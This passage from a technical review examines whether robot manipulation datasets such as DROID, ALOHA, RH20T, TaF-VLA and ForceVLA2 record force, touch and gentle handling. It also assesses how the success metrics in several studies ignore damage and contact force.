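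### What the co-training experiment tested

Khazatsky and colleagues left DROID's unsuccessful episodes out of training when they tested whether the dataset improves a policy. They report that leaving them out works well in practice, but give no comparison with a policy that also trained on them.

The test had six tasks in four locations. The robot had to close a waffle maker, put a bag of crisps on a plate, put an apple in a pot and cover it, toast something, put an eraser away in a drawer, and cook lentils. The researchers recorded between 50 and 150 demonstrations for each task. They trained one set of policies on these demonstrations alone. They co-trained two other sets on the demonstrations and a large general dataset, with half of every training batch coming from the general dataset. One of these sets used the first 40,000 successful DROID episodes that had instructions, and the other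 used a selection of Open X-Embodiment data based on Octo's.

Each policy had ten attempts per task in familiar conditions and ten in changed conditions, such as extra objects on the table or a different brand of crisps. Averaged over the tasks, co-training with DROID beat the next best method by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and by 17 in changed ones. With 60 attempts per method, the 22-point gap is about 13 attempts, so DROID very likely helped, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

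Another experiment compared two samples of 7,362 episodes, one from 20 scenes and one chosen at random from the 40,000 episodes used for co-training. The random sample led to better results in changed conditions, which suggests that part of DROID's benefit comes from its variety of scenes.

The scoring didn't account for damage. An attempt counted as a success if the crisps ended up on the plate, even if the gripper had crushed them, or if the waffle maker was shut, even if the robot had slammed it. Khazatsky and colleagues observed that policies trained with DROID moved more smoothly and precisely, but this was an impression from watching the robot. Smoother motion might well mean fewer knocks, but they didn't measure contact force.

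The policies would also have had trouble responding to a person. They received the instruction, the hand's position, how far the gripper had closed and small images from the two outside cameras. They predicted 16 steps at a time and carried out eight before using new observations. At 15 steps per second, the arm could keep moving for about half a second after somebody reached in front of it.

### Hazards edited into DROID's pictures

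Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSHACKLES*, used DROID's scenes to generate videos of hazards that nobody could responsibly stage with a real person. They took the opening frames of about 90,000 DROID videos and had a vision-language model describe the scene and the robot's motion, then write an instruction for an image editor. The editor might replace a mug with a kitchen knife, and the mug's destination with a human hand. A video generator then turned the edited picture into a clip of the robot causing the harm. Other clips show indirect hazards involving fire, electricity, water or falling objects. Yin and colleagues set aside 1,200 of the 7,200 hazardous clips for testing and paired the other 6,000 with 6,000 ordinary DROID demonstrations for training.

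Yin and colleagues added people to DROID pictures, but this doesn't show that the original dataset has none. They added hazards because recording robots as they injure people would be unethical, which would be true even if every DROID episode had a person in it. Their instructions tell the model to leave a person alone if one is already visible and replace only the object. They don't report how often this rule applied, and it may have been a precaution. The indirect hazards are also weak evidence about the original pictures. The prompts target stoves and sinks that are already there, but the editor may have added the oil in the pot or the water in the sink.

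Editing a hand into a clip adds a reason for care, but the recorded actions don't show an operator avoiding the hand. The original commands might move the gripper straight into it, so Yin and colleagues replaced the actions in the hazardous training clips with a command not to move.

Yin and colleagues first tested 13 existing policies on the hazardous scenes. They counted a response as unsafe if any of the first six action values exceeded 0.01 in absolute value at any predicted step. Ten policies responded unsafely in every scene, and the best did so in 95.67% of them. Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the 13, WoG, on their dataset, and its unsafe rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. Its success rate on ordinary simulated tasks also fell, from 46.9% to 43.8% on one robot and from 73.7% to 64.1% in one of two sets of tests on another.

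This measure counts drawing back from a hand and stabbing it as equally unsafe, so the high initial rates show that the policies kept moving, but not that they moved towards anyone. The low rate after training may partly reflect WoG learning to recognise edited pictures, because all the hazardous examples had gone through an image editor and none of the safe ones had. A test with harmless edits, such as a blue mug in place of a red one, would help to settle this. Yin and colleagues leave motions that safely resolve a hazard to future work, and none of the current clips shows an arm slowing down or moving aside for the person in front of it.

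## ALOHA and later two-armed datasets: force that is recorded only indirectly

ALOHA is a low-cost robot with two arms. Its designers chose what to record so that the gap between the commanded and measured positions of its arms and grippers would carry information about force. In DROID, the gap between the gripper's commanded and measured openings may reveal little about force.

### What the operator can feel

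*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, which cost less than $20,000 to build. Fifty times a second, the system reads the joint positions of the leader arms, which are moved by hand, and sends them as targets to larger follower arms of similar proportions. A scissor-like handle on each leader controls how far the matching gripper closes.

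The follower receives position commands from the leader but doesn't return contact forces to it. When the follower's gripper closes on an egg, the operator's handle still closes just as easily, so the operator has to judge by eye when to stop. Zhao and colleagues made the gripper's fingers see-through, which helps with this.

The operator does feel the leader arm itself. Its weight limits how fast people move and dampens small vibrations, so some of the smoothness in ALOHA recordings comes from the equipment rather than the operator's care. The equipment's control rate also affects pace. Six people took 62% longer on two delicate tasks when the rate was cut from 50 to 5 hertz.

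### How force hides in the recorded positions

ALOHA records the joint positions of the leader and follower arms at each time step. The followers' positions are part of the observation, along with images from four cameras. The leaders' positions are the action that the policy learns to predict. Zhao and colleagues chose the leaders' positions because the difference between the leader's and follower's positions determines how much force the follower's motors apply.

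In free air, the follower reaches its target and the two positions nearly agree. When an object blocks the follower, the operator can still move the leader further. The follower's controller reacts to the remaining gap by pushing harder, much as a spring pulls harder the more it stretches. For a single direction, with everything at rest, the force is

$$F = k\,(x_{\text{commanded}} - x_{\text{actual}})$$

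where $k$ is the stiffness of the controller. Take an illustrative stiffness of 500 newtons per metre. A gap of 4 millimetres then gives 2 newtons, and a gap of 20 millimetres gives 10.

Suppose the operator closes the leader to 41 millimetres for the 45-millimetre egg and to 55 for the 75-millimetre tin. The follower's measured openings are still 45 and 75, but the gaps of 4 and 20 millimetres between command and measurement show that the operator used about 2 newtons on the egg and 10 on the tin. If the dataset had stored the follower's positions as actions, both gaps would be zero and a policy could not learn either grip. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the related advice that records of humanoid robots following a person's movements should preserve the differences between intended and executed motion.

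ALOHA's policy receives the images and the follower's positions, but not its own previous command, so it has no direct reading of how hard the gripper is pressing. It can learn to command the gripper to close to 41 millimetres on an egg. If the next egg is 50 millimetres wide and the policy doesn't detect the difference in the images, the same command produces 4.5 newtons instead of 2.

### When the gap gives the wrong force

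The spring is a simplification. Each follower motor uses a PID controller, which in its standard form computes the torque at a joint from three terms:

$$\tau = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}, \qquad e = q_{\text{leader}} - q_{\text{follower}}$$

Here $q$ is a joint position and the three $K$ values are gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts. Only the first term behaves like a spring. If $K_i$ isn't zero, the force keeps growing for as long as the gap lasts, so to estimate it a researcher would need to know when contact began as well as the size of the gap.

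A gap can also appear without contact. A follower that trails its leader by one time step while moving at 20 centimetres per second is 4 millimetres behind, the same gap as a 2-newton push produces. With the spring term alone, the weight of a 200-gram mug would also pull the arm about 4 millimetres below its target.

Friction in the gears matters most for a light touch. If it can absorb or add 1 newton, a 4-millimetre gap could correspond to a force from 1 to 3 newtons. When the gap is large, the motors can saturate, reaching their maximum torque. If a gripper can't exceed 8 newtons, gaps of 20 and 30 millimetres both produce 8, although the spring formula gives 10 and 15. ALOHA's motors are weak enough that the robot struggles to twist open a sealed bottle of water.

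The same recorded gap also produces a different force on a robot with different gains. At 1,000 newtons per metre, the 4-millimetre gap produces 4 newtons, so a policy that learned to hold eggs gently on one robot could squeeze them twice as hard on another. Even on the same arm, the force that a given joint torque produces at the hand depends on the pose. A torque of 1 newton-metre at a joint produces 2 newtons at a hand 50 centimetres away and 4 newtons at 25 centimetres.

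Pressing the follower against a force gauge in several poses would settle many of these questions for a particular robot. Comparing eggs with golf balls doesn't require this calibration. If the same robot is in a similar pose and its motors stay below their limit, a consistently smaller gap on eggs probably means a gentler grip, whatever the exact stiffness.

### The original tabletop recordings

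Zhao and colleagues trained policies on six real tasks, using 50 demonstrations for most and 100 for threading a velcro tie. Several tasks call for a light touch. To open a small condiment cup, one gripper taps the cup over and nudges it into the other, which closes gently and lifts it. A finger then has to pry off the lid precisely enough not to damage the cup. In another task, the robot lays a piece of tape on a box. The researchers also picked up an egg and a light bulb by teleoperation to show what ALOHA could do, but these were not among the six training tasks.

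One person recorded all the demonstrations, so researchers can study how consistent that operator was over 50 attempts at the same cup, but not whether different operators share a habit. No other person takes part in the tasks, and the shoe-fitting task uses a mannequin's foot. The paper mentions time lost to operator mistakes but gives no rule for rejecting a real demonstration. For the simulated tasks, it specifies 50 successful demonstrations of each kind.

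The policy opened the cup in 84% of 25 trials. The researchers counted completed steps and didn't report damage or contact force. They found that predicting target joint positions worked better than predicting changes in position.

### Mobile ALOHA's wine glass and high five

*Mobile ALOHA* (Fu, Zhao and Finn, 2024) mounts the arms on a wheeled base. A tether connects the operator's waist to the base, so the operator moves it by walking while both hands move the leader arms. When the robot bumps into something, the operator feels it through the tether.

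The dataset records less about contact at the base than about contact at the arms. The operator pushes the base with its wheel motors unpowered, and the software stores the resulting velocity as the action. There is no leader base whose position could run ahead of the real one, so if the robot hits a cabinet, the recording can show that the base slowed down, but not how hard the operator was pushing. The operator can feel that collision but can't feel contact at the arms, where the recording does keep a trace of the force.

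In one of the seven tasks, the robot lifts a wine glass with one arm and wipes up spilled wine with the other. Two expert operators recorded the data for the seven tasks, including 50 demonstrations of this one. A policy that also trained on 825 older ALOHA episodes completed the task in 95% of 20 trials, compared with 50% without those episodes. The scoring covered whether the robot picked up, wiped and put down the glass. Fu and colleagues also list cracking eggs and helping a person shave among the things Mobile ALOHA can do under teleoperation, but they didn't train policies for these tasks.

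Another task comes closer to a safety convention about people than anything described so far in Open X-Embodiment or DROID. The robot drives around a kitchen island. When a person approaches from the front, it stops and gives them a high five, and it moves on only after the person has left its path. The data includes both the person's approach, in the camera images, and the robot's stop, in the velocity commands. The researchers varied people's clothing across 20 demonstrations. The trained policy completed the whole task in 85% of trials, succeeding in 90% with unfamiliar clothes and 80% with unfamiliar people.

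The researchers designed this behaviour as a task, so it isn't evidence that operators stop for people unprompted. It does suggest that a few deliberate demonstrations can teach a robot to wait. The researchers didn't report how far from the person the robot stopped or how hard its gripper touched the person's hand.

### ALOHA Unleashed: 35 operators with written protocols

In *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024), Zhao, Tompson and colleagues scaled up to more than 26,000 real episodes of five tasks: hanging a shirt, tying a shoelace, replacing a robot's finger, fitting gears onto a socket, and stacking kitchenware. They used ten robots of an improved design. The changes listed in *ALOHA 2* (2024) include redesigned grippers and gravity compensation, which offsets an arm's own weight.

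The bowls and cups in the stacking task are the objects most likely to be breakable, although the task description doesn't include their material. None of the five tasks involves another person.

Over eight months, 35 operators recorded the data without researchers supervising them. Detailed written protocols explained how to use the robots and perform each task, but the operators still behaved very differently from one another. The paper describes no rule about closing the gripper slowly on a cup, though a protocol would be a natural place for one.

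Using ten robots also makes the position gap harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report differences in how people assembled and mounted them, and note that wear and hardware changes can alter how a robot moves. If friction increases over eight months, the same gap can correspond to a different force at the end than at the start. Policies that used cameras and joint positions but no force sensor still managed tasks that require controlled pushing. They fitted at least one gear in 95% of trials and all three in 40%.

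The researchers tested one rule for discarding episodes. They had noticed that shorter episodes tend to contain fewer mistakes, so they took a random quarter of the shirt data and trained policies on progressively shorter episodes:

| Shirt episodes used for training | Number | Success on the easier version |
|---|---:|---:|
| All in the sample | 2,164 | 30% |
| Shorter than 43 seconds | 1,623 | 30% |
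| Shorter than 29 seconds | 1,082 | 55% |
| Shorter than 20 seconds | 541 | 40% |

The rule improved success up to a point, but it doesn't separate careful episodes from clumsy ones. An operator who slows down near something fragile produces a longer recording, which the rule is more likely to remove. The main shirt policy was trained on all 8,658 demonstrations, and it sometimes rehung a shirt that had fallen off the hanger.

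That policy predicts one second of motion at a time and carries it out without using new observations. If somebody reached in just after the motion began, the arm could keep moving for about a second, roughly twice as long as in the DROID experiments.

### ABC-130K: more tasks, but no mention of torque

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ABC-130K, which has 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks and totals 3,553 hours, about ten times the total length of DROID's successful episodes. The robot has two inexpensive arms, which operators control with passive leader arms that don't push back when the robot touches something.

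Rough handling could do damage in several of the tasks, such as loading plates into a dish rack, turning mugs upright, putting photos into frames, sorting laboratory equipment and tying bouquets. Allshire and colleagues group tasks by the type of contact and the precision required, so there is no category for fragile objects. They score the dish rack task by giving points for picking up each plate, placing it in the rack and placing it correctly, so a robot that knocks the plate against the rack on the way can still get full marks.

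White walls enclose the workspace on three sides to reduce visual distractions. They also make the cameras less likely to record somebody walking past. None of the tasks named in the paper involves another person.

Each episode consists of a video file and a file of states and actions. The policies take 14 joint-state values and predict target joint positions. If the files keep the operators' original targets as actions, researchers could use the position gap here too. The paper mentions no torque channel, though the released files may contain one. The paper also gives no rule for rejecting episodes.

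Operators folded boxes in such different ways that policies had difficulty learning from their demonstrations. The researchers therefore recorded 10 more hours under a stricter procedure, though they don't describe any rule about force.

ABC-130K includes an anonymous identifier for each operator, and a T-shirt folding experiment shows why this could help in studying care. Allshire and colleagues trained a policy on all operators' folding data, adding the operator's identifier to the written instruction so that they could prompt it to fold like a particular person. One operator's demonstrations averaged 59 seconds, while another's averaged 205 seconds and produced worse folds. The policy finished 8 of 10 shirts in the first operator's style and 5 of 10 in the second's, and it also reproduced the difference in fold quality. A policy trained only on the first operator's data finished 2 of 10.

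With ten trials each, the exact numbers are uncertain, but the experiment suggests that a policy can learn an operator's personal standards as well as the task, and that slow operators aren't necessarily careful. If some people in the dataset handle plates more gently than others, a similar method might let a robot copy the gentler operators without discarding everyone else's data. Researchers would first have to identify those operators, perhaps by comparing position gaps.

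### TriPilot-FF: letting operators feel the contact

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TriPilot-FF*, addressed the missing sense of touch directly. Their robot has two arms on a wheeled base. The follower tracks the leader's position, as in ALOHA, but motors in the leader arm push back when the follower meets resistance. The torque they apply at each joint is

$$\tau_{\text{leader}} = -s\,\big(\tau_{\text{follower}} - \hat g(q_{\text{follower}})\big) + \hat g(q_{\text{leader}})$$

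The expression in brackets estimates the torque due to contact by subtracting the torque needed to hold the arm up from the torque measured at the follower. The factor $s$ scales this estimate down so that the leader stays easy to move. The last term supports the leader's weight. The values of $s$ range from 0.15 to 0.6, so a contact torque of 2 newton-metres feels like 0.3 at one joint and 1.2 at another. The published settings cover the six joints of each arm but list no value for the gripper, so operators can probably feel an arm leaning on a table but perhaps not how hard the fingers squeeze.

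The operator drives the base with a foot pedal, which becomes harder to push when a laser scanner detects an obstacle in the direction of travel. In a test where a large box blocked the forward view, operators with pedal resistance succeeded in every trial and had no collisions. Without it, they succeeded in 55% of trials and averaged one collision per trial. The scanner would presumably treat a person as an obstacle too, but the tests used bins and a narrow doorway.

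Force feedback at the arms also made contact steadier. When operators held a roller against a vertical glass surface while the base moved sideways, torque varied 22% less with feedback. Steadier contact isn't necessarily gentler, because an operator could press hard and evenly. Li and colleagues don't report peak contact forces or whether objects were damaged. An appendix table lists 17% and 4% of demonstrations in two other tasks as "unsafe" without force feedback, and none with the full system, but it doesn't define "unsafe".

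The researchers then trained policies with and without the measured joint torques as an extra input. Each real-world result below comes from 25 attempts, and each simulated result comes from 50.

| Task | Success without torque | Success with torque |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passing a cube between arms (simulated) | 22% | 50% |
| Moving a cube to a goal (simulated) | 28% | 36% |
| Packing a toy pepper in a basket | 12% | 24% |
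| The same, with extra demonstrations at the table | 36% | 60% |
| Handing over a clothes hanger | 68% | 92% |
| The same, with unfamiliar clutter | 56% | 72% |

Torque helped in every comparison. Across the four real settings, policies succeeded in 62 of 100 attempts with torque and 43 without it. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the policies received torque. The main text describes it as a live input, while an appendix describes the deployed policy as using only images and proprioception, with torque kept for analysis. If the main text is right, these policies had the direct information about contact that ALOHA's policies lacked.

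Even so, higher success doesn't show that the robot used less force. Torque readings could help a policy detect that it has lost hold of the hanger and respond by gripping harder. Sarusi's plastic cup experiment measured grip force with and without force inputs, but Li and colleagues compared only task success. Repeating the hanger test with force sensors in the gripper's fingers would show whether the policy with torque handled the hanger more gently.

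## Datasets that measure force and touch

Position gaps like ALOHA's give only an indirect estimate of force. Some laboratories fit their robots with sensors that measure force or touch directly, but each kind of sensor covers only some contacts. A dataset with excellent force readings can therefore lack any record of how tightly the gripper squeezed an egg.

### What each sensor measures and misses

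A wrist force sensor sits between the arm and the gripper. It measures the total force in three directions, and the torque about three axes, on everything beyond it. It clearly registers a plate landing hard on a shelf, but not the gripper's squeeze, because the forces of the two fingers cancel, as they do in DROID's joint torques. It also misses contact further up the arm, such as an elbow leaning on a cupboard door.

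Joint torque readings can reveal contact at the elbow, because the joints between the elbow and the robot's base carry the extra load. They don't show how hard the gripper squeezes an object, and they are unreliable for light contact. Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025), in *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, estimated the force on a robot's tool from its joint torques. While the arm moved, this method could not reliably detect force changes smaller than about 3.3 newtons. Touch sensors on the same tool could detect changes of about 0.5 newtons.

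A fingertip touch sensor measures how hard the robot's fingers squeeze an object. Depending on the design, it can also show where the object presses on the finger and whether it has started to slip. It does not detect contact elsewhere on the robot. Many recent designs consist of a small camera behind a soft pad, so the recording is a video of the pad changing shape. Converting that video to newtons requires calibration, so a dataset with touch recordings may contain no force values.

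### How many datasets carry these signals

The survey by Ye and colleagues lists 44 real-robot datasets and the signals in each. Sixteen include force, torque or touch. These signals have become more common. They appear in none of the ten datasets from 2015 to 2022, eight of the 20 from 2023 to 2025, and eight of the 14 from 2026. AgiBot World Beta, with a million episodes, has force readings, and RoboMIND 2.0, with 310,000, has force, torque and touch. Baihu-VTouch has more than 1,000 hours of recordings with touch.

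The table is a good starting point for a search, but a signal listed for a dataset may not be in every episode. The table lists Open X-Embodiment as having force because some of the datasets in it do. It lists DROID as having neither force nor torque, although DROID's raw logs contain joint torques. It also lists ABC-130K as having torque, but the paper introducing that dataset doesn't mention torque, so researchers need to check the files.

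Force measurements let researchers check how gently operators handle objects. For example, fingertip sensors could show whether operators hold eggs more softly than golf balls. But a dataset with force measurements can still include rough handling, and some tasks require a hard push. SoftVTBench, a soft-object dataset that Ye and colleagues describe, pairs touch images from both fingers with a separate calculation of how each object deforms, so evaluators can detect crushing even when the robot completes the task.

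### RH20T: 110,000 episodes with force readings

Fang, Fang and colleagues (2023) compared their dataset, *RH20T*, with seven earlier public ones and found that only theirs had force sensing, though Ye and colleagues' table also lists force sensing for one of the seven, RoboSet. RH20T has more than 110,000 robot episodes covering 147 tasks, and an equal number of videos of people doing the same tasks by hand.

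Fang and colleagues wanted tasks with a lot of contact, such as cutting, plugging in and folding. They warn that an operator with a poor control device can easily drive the robot into its surroundings hard enough to trigger an emergency stop. Their operators therefore used a haptic device, a controller whose motors let them feel the forces on the robot. Tens of volunteers recorded the data, after an average of less than an hour of training.

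The project used seven combinations of arm, gripper and sensor. All seven record wrist force and torque 100 times a second, and joint torques and gripper opening ten times a second. Only one has fingertip touch sensors, which take 200 readings a second. Data from the other six can show how hard a dish landed on a rack but not how hard the gripper squeezed it.

Several tasks give operators a reason to be careful, such as putting a dish on a rack, screwing in a light bulb, stirring a beaker with a glass rod and unfolding a pair of glasses. In another task, the robot takes an object from a person's hand. Fang and colleagues also recorded some episodes in which a person cooperates with the robot or deliberately gets in its way, but the paper doesn't describe how operators responded.

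After each episode, the volunteer rated it from 0 to 9. A 0 meant the robot had entered an emergency state, for example after a hard collision. A 1 meant the task had failed, and anything higher was a judgement of quality. Successes outnumber failures by about ten to one, which implies roughly 10,000 failures. The paper doesn't report how many episodes received a 0. Researchers could test whether volunteers valued gentleness by checking whether higher-rated episodes of the same task have lower peak forces at the wrist.

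The RH20T paper's experiments didn't use force data. Fang and colleagues used camera images and actions to train a policy of the kind developed for ALOHA to pick up a block and place it on a weight. With 75 demonstrations from a new setup, the policy never placed the block in 20 attempts. When it was first trained on related RH20T episodes, it succeeded in five. This suggests the dataset helps a policy learn a task in a new place, but a block needs little care, and the researchers didn't report contact forces.

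### Two cartons that look the same

A policy trained without force readings can go wrong even if every operator was careful. For example, two opaque cartons may look identical, but one is empty, weighs 150 grams and creases if the fingers press harder than 4 newtons, while the other is full and weighs 900 grams. If friction lets each finger support a weight equal to half the force it presses with, the empty carton needs a grip of at least 1.5 newtons and the full one needs about 9. Operators who can feel the difference use 2 newtons for the empty carton and 10 for the full one.

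Suppose the dataset records grip force as an action, but the policy receives only images. If training penalises the square of the error, the best single prediction is the average:

$$F = 2p + 10(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of empty cartons. With equal numbers of each, the policy grips at 6 newtons, which creases the empty carton and drops the full one. With 80% empty cartons, it grips at 3.6 newtons, which is safe for the empty ones and still far too weak for the full ones. No operator demonstrated either force.

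Some policies can represent several possible actions instead of averaging them. Such a policy might choose 2 newtons half the time and 10 newtons the other half. It would still be wrong in about half of its attempts because the cue for choosing between them is missing, as with the four doors in the first section.

Force or touch readings can indicate how firmly a robot should grip a carton, but only after contact begins. A wrist sensor shows the carton's weight once it leaves the table, and a fingertip sensor can show the first sign of slipping. To use either reading, the robot has to start with a soft grip and tighten it if necessary. Operators who guess the weight correctly from the start don't demonstrate this, so the dataset also needs episodes in which operators adjust their grip.

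### TaF-VLA: fragile objects and written force descriptions

In *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained TaF-VLA, a policy that takes fingertip touch as input. They chose touch partly because accurate wrist sensors are expensive and fragile, and partly because a single total force doesn't show how pressure is distributed across the finger.

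The larger of the project's two datasets contains more than 10 million matched touch and force readings. A machine collected them by pressing one copy of an object into a touch sensor while pressing an identical copy into force sensors in exactly the same way. The readings therefore don't come from a robot performing a task. A network learned from these pairs which changes in the touch sensor's soft pad correspond to which forces.

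The other dataset contains more than 10,000 teleoperated episodes in over 20 kinds of scenario, with objects ranging from fragile food to heavy car parts. The operator wore an exoskeleton with the same joint structure as the robot's arm, and its joint readings became the robot's commands. Huang and colleagues don't mention any force feedback to the operator, so the operator may have had to judge the grip by eye.

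Each episode also has a written instruction about force, such as "gently secure". These were generated by a language model from the original task instruction. Its prompt included directions to consider how fragile, stiff or slippery the object was, choose a way of handling it, and avoid numbers. "Gently" therefore describes how the object should be handled according to the model, rather than how the operator handled it. The text would be the same if the operator had gripped too hard.

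These descriptions could still teach a policy what "gently" means if operators did hold fragile things more softly. Researchers could check this by comparing touch recordings from episodes labelled "gently" with those labelled "firmly", using objects of similar weight.

Huang and colleagues compared TaF-VLA with π0.5, the vision-language-action model on which they built it. They trained π0.5 on the same episodes without touch. Each policy had 15 attempts per task:

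| Task | Success without touch | Success with touch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moving a piece of chocolate | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Slicing jelly on top of a balloon | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| Inserting a test tube | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Erasing a whiteboard | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Pulling a power bank from a tight slot | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Lifting a heavy car part | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Picking up weights with tweezers | 0.0% | 33.3% |

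The first two tasks test gentleness most directly. The chocolate had to arrive without breaking or surface damage, and the knife had to cut through the jelly without bursting the balloon. The chocolate result, 14 successes against 11, could be due to chance. The jelly result, eight against two, is more convincing. But the success rates don't distinguish between kinds of failure, so a broken chocolate counts the same as a dropped one. Huang and colleagues also report no peak forces, and they define a test in which the robot must lift a crisp intact but give no result for it.

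Touch sensing helped in other tasks because it let the robot press harder. The policies without touch often lost the weights and the power bank because they gripped too weakly. As with TriPilot-FF, a higher success rate therefore doesn't imply a gentler grip.

The policy with touch takes the last five sensor readings as input. When Huang and colleagues gave it only the latest one, success at slicing jelly fell from 53.3% to 26.7%. They explain that a steady grip and one that is starting to slip can look the same in a single touch image. A dataset that stores only occasional touch images could lose the changes that distinguish the two.

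### ForceVLA2: force as an action

In *ForceVLA2*, Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,000 episodes of five tasks: pressing a bottle, wiping a vase, cleaning a board, finding a plate in a sandbox and assembling gears. Operators moved a leader arm that let them feel the forces on the robot. A sensor near the gripper measured force and torque 300 times a second, which is 20 times DROID's recording rate and fast enough to catch many short knocks.

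The version prepared for training may keep less detail. It has about 500,000 time steps, or an average of 500 per episode. At 300 steps a second, an episode of that length would last less than two seconds, which is too short to clean a board, so this version almost certainly uses a lower rate.

The dataset is distinctive because its actions include force. At each step, the policy predicts how the gripper should move and how much force it should apply. Li and colleagues also used changes in the force readings to divide the episodes into stages, and the policy receives a short text prompt identifying the current stage.

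ForceVLA2 succeeded 66% of the time on average, over 20 attempts per task. In the same team's tests, π0, the model that ForceVLA2 extends, succeeded 18% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 31% of the time. ForceVLA, an earlier design that receives force readings but doesn't predict force, reached 35%. Adding force readings to π0's inputs without redesigning the model didn't improve its success rate, which was 17%. Including force in a dataset may therefore help little if the policy's design makes poor use of it.

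Li and colleagues don't say what the vase and plate, which sound breakable, were made of, whether anything broke, or how high the forces peaked. They do report that the policies they compared with ForceVLA2 often pressed hard enough to overload the robot's arm when pressing the bottle or cleaning the board. When somebody turned the vase partway through the wiping task, those policies tended to continue along the old path and press into the vase, while ForceVLA2 slid along the new surface.

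The demonstrations aren't uniformly gentle, and they shouldn't be. Forces in the bottle task point mostly downwards, as expected when pressing. Li and colleagues count a moment as wiping only if the force exceeds 10 newtons. In the plate task, forces cluster around zero, which Li and colleagues interpret as gentle probing. That may be right, but readings would also be near zero when the gripper touched nothing, so separating those moments from contact would strengthen the evidence.

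### TacClaw-Infinity: a million episodes without a robot

Touch datasets can be much larger when collecting them doesn't require a robot. For *TacClaw-Infinity*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distributed 200 handheld grippers with touch sensors to more than 20 organisations. People used the grippers for tasks in homes, shops, factories and laboratories, recording more than 10,000 hours and a million episodes. Since nobody steered a robot, the recordings aren't teleoperation, but a robot can learn from the gripper's path, opening and touch readings.

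Zhu and colleagues also measured how light a touch people could feel through three handheld grippers. Nine blindfolded volunteers slowly closed the jaws on a force gauge and said "stop" when they first felt contact. The average force at that point was 0.11 newtons with the TacClaw gripper, 0.49 with a trigger-operated gripper and 2.0 with one that uses sliding finger loops. A person using the third gripper might already be pressing at 2 newtons, the right force for the empty carton, before feeling anything. A gripper's design can therefore limit how gentle a demonstration is, even when the person is careful.

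Policies trained on this data worked on three kinds of robot. Adding touch data raised π0.5's average success rate across three tasks from 50% to 74%, with most of the gain in sorting bottles and wiping a vase. The tests measured only success, not grip force.

### Reaching into a crowded cabinet

Brouwer and colleagues come closest to testing whether force readings make a learned policy gentler. Their robot reached into a cabinet shelf crowded with 25 to 28 objects, found the only red object at the back and pulled it out. It carried a narrow tool with a suction cup at the end, a camera, and touch sensors along both sides. The robot could almost never reach the red object without touching others, which could jam against the cabinet's walls, so it had to push through without using too much force.

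The researchers set limits for excessive force by steering the robot into a plastic cup until it cracked and into a cardboard tea box until it buckled or tore, three times each. For each trial, they took the largest total force on the tool and the largest force at any one point on the touch sensors. They averaged each measure over the trials and rounded up, which gave limits of 26 newtons for the total force and 6 newtons at a single point.

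They then multiplied each limit by 0.8 seconds, the time they allowed for a reaction, because brief contact is less harmful than a long push:

$$I_{\text{net}} = 26 \times 0.8 = 20.8\ \text{N s}, \qquad I_{\text{peak}} = 6 \times 0.8 = 4.8\ \text{N s}$$

Pressing at one point with 6 newtons for 0.8 seconds would reach the second limit. The single-point force is the better guide to damage, but the touch sensors that measure it cover only the tool. The total force comes from the joint torques, so it includes contacts that those sensors miss.

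These limits equal the average force that caused damage, with no safety margin, so some cups and boxes could break below them. A short, sharp knock might also crack a cup without reaching either limit. Checking these limits still comes much closer to measuring gentleness than checking task success alone.

The training data consisted of 100 demonstrations. The operator steered the robot with a small desktop controller while watching the camera image and the touch readings on a screen. Part of the display grew brighter as the force rose and turned red at 80% of a limit. If the operator exceeded a limit on force over time, the episode ended automatically and the operator had to record that scene again, so the training data was gentle by the researchers' own definition.

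Brouwer and colleagues used these demonstrations to train four policies of the same design. One received touch readings and the total force, one only touch, one only the total force, and one neither. Each attempted the same 40 new scenes, with a time limit of two minutes.

All three policies with some form of force sensing succeeded more often than the one without, used excessive force less often and finished faster. The policy with both kinds of reading did best, with a success rate 80% higher in relative terms, or 18 successes for every ten without force sensing. The researchers also counted moments when a force exceeded its limit and the tool then moved less than half a centimetre over the next 0.8 seconds. There were 412 such moments without force readings and 22 with both kinds. (One long jam could produce several of these moments, so they aren't 412 separate accidents.)

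Gentle demonstrations weren't enough by themselves, since all four policies learned from equally gentle ones. Brouwer and colleagues suspect that the policy without force readings learned false cues. Suppose the operator often felt pressure on the left and then moved to the right, while the side of a yellow box happened to be in view. A policy with only the camera image might learn to move to the right whenever it sees yellow. It may then respond firmly to the wrong cue, unlike the policy in the carton example, which averages two responses because it has no cue.

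### Could a force limit replace gentle demonstrations?

Engineers can also set a maximum force in the robot's controller. If the arm can never press harder than 5 newtons, operators might not need to show it how to be gentle. A limit applies even in situations that no operator recorded, and it can act faster than many policies. The cabinet policy carries out 0.8 seconds of motion before it uses new observations, and Huang and colleagues found that forces during jelly slicing could rise faster than TaF-VLA could change its plan. Better demonstrations wouldn't remove these delays.

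A force limit works only if the robot can measure that force. A wrist sensor can't measure how hard the gripper squeezes, and a 2-newton contact couldn't be detected reliably from the joint torques in the cabinet experiment. The limit also has to suit the object, because the robot drops the full carton at 2 newtons and crushes the empty one at 10.

A more sophisticated controller could handle the cartons without demonstrations of gentleness by starting at 2 newtons and tightening the grip whenever a fingertip sensor detects slipping. For simple grasps, this seems a strong alternative to learning from operators if the sensor detects the slip early enough.

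Limiting the force would solve less of the problem in the cabinet, because a robot that stops moving when it reaches 6 newtons may keep pressing at 6 newtons. It has to back away, choose another route and still reach the red object within two minutes. A force limit doesn't specify how to do this, but the operators' demonstrations show it.

In *ForceVLA2*, Li and colleagues point out that when a policy commands only position, the force depends on the stiffness of the surroundings, which the robot doesn't know. Pressing one millimetre into a plate produces much more force than pressing one millimetre into a sponge. If the policy also outputs a target force, it can learn from demonstrations how much force a task needs, and the controller can adjust the position to maintain that force.

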